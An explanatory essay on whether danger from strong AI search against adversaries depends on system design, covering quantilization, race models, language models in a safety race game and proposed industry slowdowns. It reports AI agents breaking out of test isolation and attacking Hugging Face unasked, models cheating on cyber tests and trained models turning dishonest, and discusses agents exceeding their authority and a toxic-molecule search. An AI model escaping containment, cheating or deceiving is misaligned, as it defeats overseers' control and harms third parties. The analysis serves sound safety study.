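The selection effect works the same way with or without an opponent, but opponents may add another problem. They reject or counter whatever they see through, so a winning output is often one that its victim cannot see through. The person using the search may then miss its side effects too. This is an inference that depends on how far the user and the victim share blind spots.

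Suppose 100 sales scripts each contain a hidden trick. Customers filter out the 80 scripts whose tricks they spot, so 20 succeed. If the seller also spots 80% of tricks, but independently of the customers, he catches 16 of those 20, whereas if he notices exactly what the customers notice, he catches none. A search for a bridge design has no such filter, because nobody rejects a design for being easy to understand.

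In chess, the inference is harmless. A program may suggest a move whose purpose neither player understands, and the move may win for that reason. But it has almost no side effects for anyone to miss, because it changes only the position on the board, and at worst it loses the game.

A real sales script does have side effects, since it can leave customers with something they regret buying. But the inference fails for many false claims, because the seller knows things the customer doesn't. For example, a seller who had handled El and Zou's watch case would immediately notice an invented claim about silicone if he read the script before using it.

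The inference is stronger when a script works for reasons that neither side understands. Suppose one phrase sells well mainly because it appeals to people who are lonely or in debt. Those customers may not realise why they bought, and the seller may see nothing wrong with the wording. The seller could find the harm by checking who bought the product and how they fared, but a search that scores scripts by sales never collects that information.

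## Does the danger depend on how the AI is built?

A sales script that exploits lonely customers does the same damage whether a chatbot, a planning program or a room full of copywriters came up with it. The design-independence claim generalises from cases like this. It says that strong search against adversarial targets is dangerous whatever kind of AI system does it. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

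1. Some users gain from outputs that defeat opponents.
2. Strong search finds effective outputs that people did not foresee.
3. Many of these outputs work by exploiting someone, disabling something or taking resources, and some harm third parties.
4. Using such an output causes the harm, whatever produced it.
5. So the danger remains across designs.

A system's design here means its parts, its training and what it has access to. The design doesn't include the score, which the user usually supplies. For example, the tenant could keep the same language model but ask her friend to mark the drafts for politeness instead.

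### Testing the premises

Some users clearly gain from beating an opponent, and they keep paying for search because they are competing for a fixed prize. But the gain depends on the rules. A frequent batch auction, for example, takes away most of the reward for being a few microseconds faster, so a regulator can largely remove the gain in one contest while it remains in others.

Strong search also produces surprises. GPT-6 Astra found a way through a network where nobody had planted one, and much simpler programs can surprise people too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, which feed a piece of software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws for years on a scale no person could match, although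 they have no motives and cannot act on what they find.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) questions whether search will surprise people everywhere. It argues that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limits are so severe that a machine can far outperform people. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI out-persuades elite debaters and professional canvassers, but their participants had at most a £1 bonus to lose, so the prediction about self-interest is still open.

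It is harder to show that a search for effective outputs will lead to harmful ones. If the tenant doubles her drafts, her chance of getting the flat rises from a half to two-thirds. Halving her rival's drafts instead, perhaps by spreading a rumour that the flat is damp, would raise her chance by the same amount. A search that scores plans only by her chance of winning will pick whichever is easier.

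But plenty of winning outputs help other people. A shop can beat its rival by charging less, and a drug company by making a better drug. Rules can also limit the damage, as in chess, where a program takes its opponent's pieces and nothing else. Nobody has measured how often the outputs that win real contests do harm, and the evidence from experiments is mixed. In El and Zou's social media tests, for example, training made false posts more common with one model and less common with the other. The word "many" in the third premise is therefore only a reasonable guess.

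### The same generator with its score reversed

The fourth premise is that an output's effects don't depend on its origin. The best-known illustration is a 2022 drug-design study by Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and her co-authors. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the study as turning a thought experiment about optimising for harm into a computational proof.

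*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, describes an experiment with a generative model that normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. Researchers reversed the score so that the model rewarded these molecules instead. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

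Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. The toxicity figures for the new structures are predictions, and a search for the highest prediction tends to favour molecules whose toxicity is overestimated. The study also does not cover how hard the molecules would be to make. It does show that a system with no motives and no ability to act can search for harmful outputs as readily as for helpful ones. The same model did both, and the only difference was the score, which a user can change.

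A list of candidates is still a long way from an injury. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also depends on materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can intervene at each of those steps. The fourth premise is true of an output that somebody has managed to use. It doesn't say how many outputs get that far. The chance of harm is a product of three chances:

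P(harm) = P(the system proposes a harmful output) × P(someone uses it) × P(it does damage when used)

Suppose a planning tool proposes a harmful plan in 20% of contests, its owner carries out half of those plans, and half of the plans carried out do damage. The risk is 5% per contest. Suppose another design proposes harmful plans in only 2% of contests, and its owner's lawyers approve one in ten of them. If half of the plans carried out still do damage, the risk is 0.1%, a fiftieth as much. The fourth premise covers only the chance that a plan does damage once it is carried out. The conclusion therefore follows if "the danger remains" means the risk is above zero, but not if it means the risk is the same for both designs.

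### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, makes a much bolder claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers all the possible plans, written in a formal language, that would achieve an extremely hard technological goal, such as running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed (fast whole-brain emulation). He expects that if one of these plans were picked at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, pressing a button to carry it out would almost certainly kill everyone.

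Bensinger gives three reasons why the vast majority of successful plans, though not all, would be lethal. First, achieving a goal this hard usually takes knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats, whatever its goal. Third, people are both a source of resources and a potential threat, since they need land, food and energy that the plan could use, and they might build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger lies "in the task itself" and not in anything murky about agents or self-awareness.

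If he is right, an AI that only recommends plans is not much safer than one that carries them out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised dialogue with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, makes the same point about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In the dialogue, somebody asks the oracle for plans to cure cancer and intends to reject any harmful ones. Wentworth's character expects most plans that work to involve seizing resources in ways that hurt people. A reader would have to go through many bad plans before finding a good one, and might not recognise the bad ones.

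The sharpest criticism came from Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, whose reply Bensinger copied beneath his post. Pope objected that training a neural network is nothing like drawing at random from everything that works. A defender of the post answered that training is still a random draw, only with a different bias. Pope replied that any process can be described that way, and that to predict disaster, Bensinger would have to say which plans the bias favours and how it differs from the bias of human learning.

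Pope is right that a random draw is evidence about AI only if AI systems choose plans in a similar way. Language models learn from human writing, so their plans start out looking fairly human. Bensinger replies that a system doesn't have to be human to imitate one, any more than a weather model has to be a cloud, though he concedes in a footnote that a random draw is not a good approximation of machine learning. He argues that people trust plans because most are weak or come from human brains, and he expects AI plans to have neither protection. There is some evidence that training on a score can make a model behave less like an ordinary person. The Old Bailey prosecutors, for example, made up far more once their reward depended only on the juror's belief.

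Another commenter doubted that lethal plans would dominate even in a random draw. Suppose the shortest safe plan takes 1,000 bits to write down and the shortest plan that takes over the world takes 1,010. If each extra bit halves a plan's chance of being drawn, the safe plan is 1,024 times as likely as the lethal one. Lethal plans would be more likely overall only if they had more than 1,024 times as many working versions. They might, because a plan that controls everything can still work despite many mistakes. But the result depends on the actual lengths and numbers of versions, which nobody knows or can work out.

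Another objection in the comments is that short plans for very hard goals would mostly amount to "build an extremely clever AI and do what it says". The argument then looks circular, because the danger comes from the AI inside the plan. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step, since the plan still kills everyone. His reply defends the claim about random plans, but leaves that claim giving less support to the idea that the danger doesn't depend on how the AI is built. If the plan is lethal because it builds a badly designed AI, design matters a great deal.

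### Who chooses the plan

Alex Turner, who thinks well-designed agents would avoid fooling their own judges, replied to Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI picks its next action, including its goals and its habits of search. He separates two claims that Bensinger treats as one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI similar reasons to seek power. Success-conditioned convergence, Turner's term, is the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger's thought experiment is about plans, but Turner argues that it still assumes something about psychology, because someone has to specify how the AI draws from those plans.

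Turner illustrates this with two planners. One looks through the available plans and returns

the plan p with the highest P(success | p)

A reckless planner picks the plan most likely to succeed. A careful planner does the same but considers only safe plans. If the best dangerous plan has a 75% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, the reckless planner picks the dangerous plan. The careful planner picks the safe one and gives up five percentage points, which Turner calls the alignment tax. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the planner accepts it depends on how the planner is designed. The danger comes from the task itself only if no safe plan can work.

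One commenter replied that counting plans can still explain what happens in practice. For example, someone might close a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, hoping to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left. With 100 particles, this works about 14% of the time. With 1,000, it works about once in 1,400 attempts, and with the number in a real container it effectively never works. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and close the door so that they passed only one way. The result therefore depends on how the door is closed, but counting arrangements still explains well why people fail. The commenter left open whether AI planners are more like ordinary people at the door or the device.

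Existing experiments put them somewhere in between. The best remedy Wei and colleagues tried made their prosecutors much less dishonest, which chance alone would not explain, but more than a quarter of the dishonest tactics remained.

Competition also affects which planner people use. Turner notes in passing that appealing to reckless planners' higher profits is an argument about economics. If two firms compare the planners above by success rate, and others bear the harm, both will buy the one that succeeds 75% of the time. Buying AI systems by how often they win is itself a search over designs, and it scores designs the way the reckless planner scores plans. This supports the design-independence claim better than the random draw does. The argument weakens if the buyer has to pay for the harm.

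### Where the argument stops working

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tested the cancer dialogue in its comments by replacing "cure cancer" with winning a chess game against a grandmaster, solving a famous problem in mathematics, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The wording works equally well each time, but the conclusion is plainly false for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo was willing to accept the conclusion for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should be more like that than like winning at chess.

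One commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a goal is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Mathematics can be extremely hard, but a proof doesn't need other people's money or cooperation the way a company does. Another commenter thought that building a product in an established industry with strong competitors would probably require a dangerous system, because outwitting competitors is similar to outwitting people in general.

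Ngo replied to such arguments that a system need not be good at everything. Evolution shaped people to pursue goals in the world much more than to do mathematics, so a machine might overtake them at science while remaining comparatively poor at seizing power. The results in games fit this hope, although KataGo and Ataraxos could act only inside a game. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI built as a general model, fits it less well because it both solves research mathematics and breaks into networks.

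For adversarial targets, the claim requires much weaker assumptions than Bensinger's. Developing whole-brain emulation involves no opponent, so he has to argue that people would get hurt as a by-product. In a contest, the score can directly reward hurting an opponent, so no assumption about random plans is necessary. But the harm, such as a bankrupt shop or a misled voter, is normally limited to the scale of the contest and falls short of the end of humanity.

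### Four ways to win a price war

Two ferry companies serve an island. Each carries 1,000 passengers a week at $10, and each passenger costs $8 to carry, so each company makes $2,000 a week. One of them wants to win outright, and it could put the problem to any of these:

- A text predictor with a filter. The language model drafts plans, and a second program blocks drafts that mention deception or crime. Staff choose among the rest.
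- A planning tool. It simulates how the rival and the passengers would respond, then ranks thousands of plans by expected profit. It can't act.
- An autonomous agent. It plans in the same way, but can also change fares, spend money, send email and use the internet.
- A human team with narrow tools. Three managers have a spreadsheet that forecasts demand and a program that records the rival's fares.

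All four could come up with a plan to cut the fare to $6 until the rival closes, then charge $14. The rival has to match the low fare and loses $2,000 a week, so if it has $40,000 in reserve, it lasts 20 weeks. The price war costs the winner $4,000 a week compared with leaving the fare alone, or $80,000 in total. Afterwards the winner has the route to itself. If 1,600 of the 2,000 passengers still travel at $14, it makes $9,600 a week and recovers the cost of the price war in less than 11 weeks.

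The islanders, who are third parties, save $160,000 during the price war if the same number travel. They then pay $6,400 a week more than they did before it, so their savings are gone after 25 weeks. Some of them also stop travelling. The plan fails if a new company starts a ferry soon enough, and it may break competition law. The plan is short, and nothing about it depends on who wrote it.

Other harms depend heavily on the design:

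| Harm | Text predictor with filter | Planning tool | Autonomous agent | Human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival closes and fares rise | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hidden charges mislead passengers | Possible if the filter misses them | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Someone breaks into the rival's booking system | Only if a person does it | Only if a person does it | Possible without an order | Only if a person does it |
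| Fares run out of control overnight | No | No | Possible | No |
| The war continues after managers call it off | No | No | Possible | No |

The dangers in the last three rows come from access and autonomy. The break-in is realistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Fares can also spiral upward without any ill will, as the price of a biology book did when two pricing programs on Amazon were setting it. A ferry company can avoid most of this by keeping its agent disconnected from the internet and the fare system. But a programmer could link the planning tool to the fare system in an afternoon, and the tool would then have much of the agent's power to do harm.

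The filter helps less as the search produces more drafts. Suppose one draft in ten contains a harmful trick, and the filter independently misses one harmful draft in ten. Each draft then has a 1% chance of being harmful and getting through. With 50 drafts, the chance that at least one harmful draft gets through is about 40%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If the trick raises expected profit, a draft containing it will probably appear near the top of the staff's list, though they can still reject it if they notice the trick.

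Strength also explains much of the difference between the planning tool and the human team. Suppose one plan in 1,000 uses a loophole that nobody at either company has thought of. Managers who discuss ten plans have about a 1% chance of finding it, whereas a tool that ranks 10,000 will almost certainly find it. The team could carry out any plan the tool proposes, but would need years to consider as many. A team with enough time, or a simple program with enough computing, would find the same loophole, though people sometimes treat this as a difference between humans and AI.

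### Three versions of the claim

People who say that the danger doesn't depend on design can mean quite different things.

The weakest version is that any design strong enough to find an effective output can lead to harm. The evidence for this is very good. The drug-design model had no goals of its own, fuzzers have no goals at all, and Enron's staff exploited the electricity market before language models existed. But this version is not very informative, because accountants and chemistry textbooks can also lead to harm.

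The experiments best fit the middle version, that design reduces the danger but does not remove it. AISI found that training details substantially affected how often models cheated in its cyber tests, but all five models cheated sometimes. Penalties and honest examples reduced the Old Bailey prosecutors' dishonesty but did not eliminate it. In the ferry example, taking away access removes only three of the five harms. No design tested so far has brought the harm down to zero while keeping the search strong, though these results don't rule out a future design that does far better.

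The same evidence shows that the strongest version, that design is irrelevant, is false. Even Bensinger doesn't hold it. He writes that a safe system would need machinery that draws from "a much narrower space of plans", powerful enough to be useful but far less dangerous. He thinks nobody knows how to build such machinery, which would make good design hard but not irrelevant.

The middle version leaves open how much design matters, which probably depends on the harm. Design hardly matters for predatory fares, because the user wants the harmful plan and any competent system can supply it. It may matter more than anything else when an AI commits a break-in that no one asked for.

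### Motives and institutions

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think the danger depends mostly on the system's own goals and its freedom to act. Ngo objected to an early draft of Bensinger's post because it listed goal-seeking agents under misconceptions, while he considered them the core of his worry. An agent with the wrong goal can keep going, gather resources and work around the people who try to stop it, whereas a planning tool does nothing after its owner closes the program. One mistake in the agent's design could therefore do unlimited harm.

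An AI's goals can also protect people. Turner says that an AI averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people. The AI averse to lying could also refuse to write the ferry company's hidden charges, which a fuzzer or a fare calculator cannot do. But this protection is weaker when the user has the harmful goal, because a ruthless ferry owner could switch from an AI that refused to a perfectly obedient planner that would do whatever the owner wanted.

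Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on institutions to limit the danger. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will keep growing, and would rather stop capable systems from gaining power than rely on giving powerful systems the right goals. A company can give an agent only the access its job requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when a measurement passes a set limit. They don't think a person should approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

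They are also less pessimistic about races than the contest formula would suggest. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines cut corners on safety while other people suffered the accidents, and in their account such a race ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs. They cite self-driving cars as a recent example. Waymo was the most cautious of the main companies and leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety contributed to Waymo's success, but four companies are too few to be sure. Crashes are also unusually visible, whereas an islander who pays $14 for a ferry ticket sees a high fare but cannot tell that an AI planned it through search.

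The central disagreement between the two camps is whether an AI system can get power that nobody gave it. If it can't, good rules about access and liability will contain a system with bad goals. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that it sometimes can, because the agents broke out of a test that was supposed to isolate them. An institutionalist could fairly answer that OpenAI's isolation was poor and that better security would have contained them. Both camps would want the isolation fixed, but they would disagree about whether to spend the next year's budget on strengthening it further or on building agents that don't try to escape.

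Some dangers fit neither picture well. Analysts writing in Lawfare gave the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, which need not involve misuse or a system failure. The two sides' AI planners could work as designed, with no motives of their own, and still give both governments stronger reasons to strike first. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because its capabilities are secret and its dynamics are different. Their remedy for a race requires a regulator that can make each competitor pay for the harm it does, and no regulator has that power over two rival states.

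## Limiting the search, and whether limits survive competition

If strong search causes the danger, people can search less hard. The tenant could do this in three ways. She could satisfice, which means accepting the first output that is good enough, by sending the first letter that her friend marks eight or higher. She could restrict what the model may search, for example by letting it only fill in the facts on a standard form. Or she could generate a thousand ordinary letters and send one at random from the ten that score best, which AI safety researchers call quantilization.

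Satisficing, or accepting a good enough score, suits a fixed goal for which a higher score would bring no benefit. But it doesn't limit how a system reaches that score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, points out in *New paper* (2015) that a satisficing agent might build another agent that maximises the score, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result.

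Restricting the search works as long as the AI stays within the limits. A standard form leaves no room for threats or rumours, though the tenant can still enter false information. An agent that can run commands is much harder to keep within limits, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed quantilization in the paper that MIRI's article summarises. Her method starts with ordinary behaviour, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by its likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, by the same relative weights. The method imitates ordinary behaviour when q is 1 and becomes a search for the single best action as q shrinks towards zero.

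Suppose ordinary behaviour produces letter a with probability γ(a). The quantilizer produces it with probability at most γ(a)/q, because the letters it keeps share out the probability of those it discards. Expected harm is the sum, over all letters, of each letter's probability times the harm it does. Since no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

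Suppose one ordinary letter in a million would do serious harm, and q is 0.01. The chance of sending a harmful letter is then at most one in 10,000, even if every harmful letter scores near the top. If harmful letters score highest, a search through several million letters would probably find one and send it.

The tenant doesn't need to know which letters are harmful, or even what kind of harm to look for. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but optimizing the choice as hard as possible might select the rotten one.

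Each halving of q adds one bit of search strength and doubles the limit on harm. Taylor proved that quantilization is the best strategy under such a limit. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) contrasts quantilization with full optimisation, which guarantees no such limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is useful only if ordinary behaviour is already very safe. Suppose, as before, that 5% of the tenant's drafts contain an invented detail that raises the score by one standard deviation. With q at 0.01, the guarantee limits the share of selected drafts with an invention to a hundred times 5%, which is more than 100% and therefore no limit at all. If scores follow a bell curve, about 36% of the top 1% of drafts contain an invention. Quantilization protects against rare disasters but does little about common faults. Ordinary military plans would be an especially poor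 starting point because many of them aim to destroy things.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted starting point would come from. People's past behaviour is one candidate, because tenants have written to landlords for generations without causing a catastrophe, but a language model's drafts only imitate it. Giving every possible outcome equal weight would offer little protection, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantilizer that does this, among other decision rules.

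Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A risk of one in 10,000 per letter becomes a risk of almost 10% over 1,000 letters. Combinations of choices can be worse. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each from the top eighth of its options, and harm follows only when both choices come from the top eighth. Ordinary behaviour causes the harm once in 64 tries, while the agent causes it every time. The risk rises 64-fold, although the limit for each choice is eightfold. Ranking whole sequences of choices would restore the eightfold limit, but the number of sequences grows very quickly with the number of choices.

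Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If ordinary behaviour is tolerable only because its hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, picking high-scoring actions could multiply the harms and lose the benefits.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A programmer could easily write code to pick one of the ten best drafts in a thousand, but finding a trustworthy source of drafts is hard.

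### Against an unrestrained rival

Suppose the tenant quantilizes while a rival applicant for the same flat sends the best of a million drafts. Both use the same model, and scores follow a bell curve. Her letter, picked at random from the top 1%, averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and his averages about 4.9. She wins about once in 10,000 times, because an ordinary draft would beat the best of a million about once in a million tries, and picking from the top 1% makes her 100 times as likely to do so. That factor of 100 limits how often she sends a brilliant letter as well as how often she sends a disastrous one.

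The limit costs her much less if the landlord is a poor judge. The table assumes that the landlord's opinion of each letter is its score plus an independent error:

| Standard deviation of the landlord's error | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 44% |

In the last row, luck decides most contests, and the rival writes a million drafts to gain a few percentage points. If the goal is fixed, the limit does not reduce her chance of success, as long as the top 1% of drafts meet the standard.

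A limit can also help a competitor win if its search would otherwise exploit errors in its own scoring. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, played better with a penalty that kept it close to its usual moves. Competitors have strong reason to adopt such a limit even without an agreement, but little reason to limit their search when the goal is to outdo rivals, the score is accurate and other people bear the harm.

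### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about siren worlds, modelled this pressure with Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and extend it. Several teams race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and

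score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's victory. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.4. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8. Overtaking would then be worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up, and losing safely would be worth 0.6. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth s − 0.2 to the runner-up and losing is worth 0.6s. These are equal when s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

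In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's lead tends to be smaller. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about their positions in it.

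Bova and colleagues study a remedy called a windfall clause, in which the teams promise to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each pledges half and values the donated half as much as its own winnings. Their effective enmity falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. The promise might be hard to enforce, because a winner that rich could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

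The model assumes that every gain in safety brings an equal loss of speed. This assumption is too pessimistic where careful work also makes a product better, as it may have for Waymo's self-driving cars.

### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play a simpler race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development adds 1 to a company's progress, while unsafe development adds 1.5 and earns more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ends, the company that is ahead wins a prize of 100.

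The winner, but not the loser, may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of this loss is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe work, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. People in an earlier experiment with the same game averaged 56%, but they differed from one another far more than runs of any one model did. Players with similar averages can also behave differently. Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, whereas people's choices depended mostly on what their opponent had just done.

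When Pham and colleagues changed the instructions to describe a company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company in a real race writes its own instructions, so a model's safe behavior under neutral instructions is a weak safeguard.

Some of the play may reflect confusion about the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven above, Qwen2.5-7B, on how well it understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the game only 22% of the time. The game also leaves out the worst feature of Armstrong's race, because an unsafe winner ruins only itself.

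Adding rivals did not steadily increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is poor evidence against Armstrong's prediction, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

### Whether restraint can last

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the same problem on a much longer timescale in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes two ways competition can turn out badly. The first is a negative-sum contest, which leaves everyone worse off than some available agreement would, as when two applicants both pay for drafts and neither gains an advantage. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these contests because every party would gain from coordinating.

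He worries more that good values might themselves be a handicap. An honest competitor can't copy a strategy of lying and stay honest, and a competitor that protects vulnerable people has more to defend. Optimists sometimes overlook this when they assume that people with good values can copy any strategy a ruthless rival uses and then put the gains to better use.

Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Others can't bargain with it to stop, because it wants to burn resources for its own sake.

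The usual answer is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming too powerful. Carlsmith finds the control this would require frightening too, since it could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would still need a good deal of it. One commenter disagreed, putting the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, though this is a guess, since there is no data on wars between galaxies. On that view, ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. In the talk, Carlsmith had already said he was surprised by how confident people are that defence has the advantage.

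Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks market competition could favour selfish AI systems even if nobody sets out to build them. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, summarises his 2023 argument. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, some spread faster than others, and new ones resemble those they came from. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, so he expects selection to favour selfish and power-seeking ones. For instance, an agent that breaks the law whenever it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it.

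Even a small advantage would compound. Suppose 1% of companies use the less scrupulous agent, and the ratio of companies that use it to companies that don't grows by 10% a month. Half of all companies would be using it after about four years.

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Engineers plan their changes, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes start from scratch. Buyers can select for obedience, as breeders selected for docile dogs, so fierce competition between companies need not produce ruthless machines. They accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

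This reply is reassuring about AI systems that turn on their owners, but much less so about adversarial targets, because people also breed dogs to guard and to fight. A company that keeps whichever sales model sells most is selecting models for their effect on customers, who have no say in which model is kept. In the monthly growth example, however, the trend would reverse if a law cost users of the unscrupulous agent more than they gained from it.

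### Limiting everyone at once

Competitors that would fall behind if they held back alone might hold back together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown, because such tools did not yet exist. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

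On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also made more detailed proposals, setting out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks before every new training run, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

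The Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes two more principles, which would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the strongest models advance. At first, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as companies proved their safeguards.

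An agreement must first define what it limits. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that different labs calculate perplexity differently. It also doesn't account for search. In Jones's Hex experiments, about fifteen times as much search could make up for a tenfold cut in a player's training. The proposals mostly cover the development of new models, so a company could still generate a million candidates with a model it already had.

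Competition law is another obstacle, because a private agreement between rivals to slow down might count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

Inspectors must then be able to detect a breach. Embedded evaluators could examine a company's training runs and perhaps its records of large searches, but not a foreign state's secret programme or what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Some progress can continue even during a genuine pause. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the delay. If Armstrong's race model is right, inspectors should also be careful about revealing how far ahead each company is, and might do better to report only whether it has kept the rules.

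Enforcement has to make cheating unprofitable. When two applicants promise to write only 5 drafts each, an applicant who breaks the promise raises their average profit from 45 to about 60. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of about 31 is enough to cancel the gain. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be about 153, which is about 1.5 times the value of the flat.

Amodei argues that only a law can bind every company, and suggests giving the government power to block training or releases. OpenAI did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An American law would still leave foreign rivals free to continue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but agreeing on that principle would not by itself create a system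 of inspections and penalties.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs and small developers can't. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but would let regulators decide where the frontier begins. Exempting other developers would ease their burden but leave small open-weight models unregulated.

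The companies may also profit from a joint slowdown, since each new model costs more than the last. This gives critics a reason to suspect their motives, but it makes an agreement more plausible. Nvidia, which sells the chips used to build AI systems, would lose orders, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown.

It is also unclear how much a short delay would help. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

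By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The companies had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary and left them to police themselves. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and a company lobbyist promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

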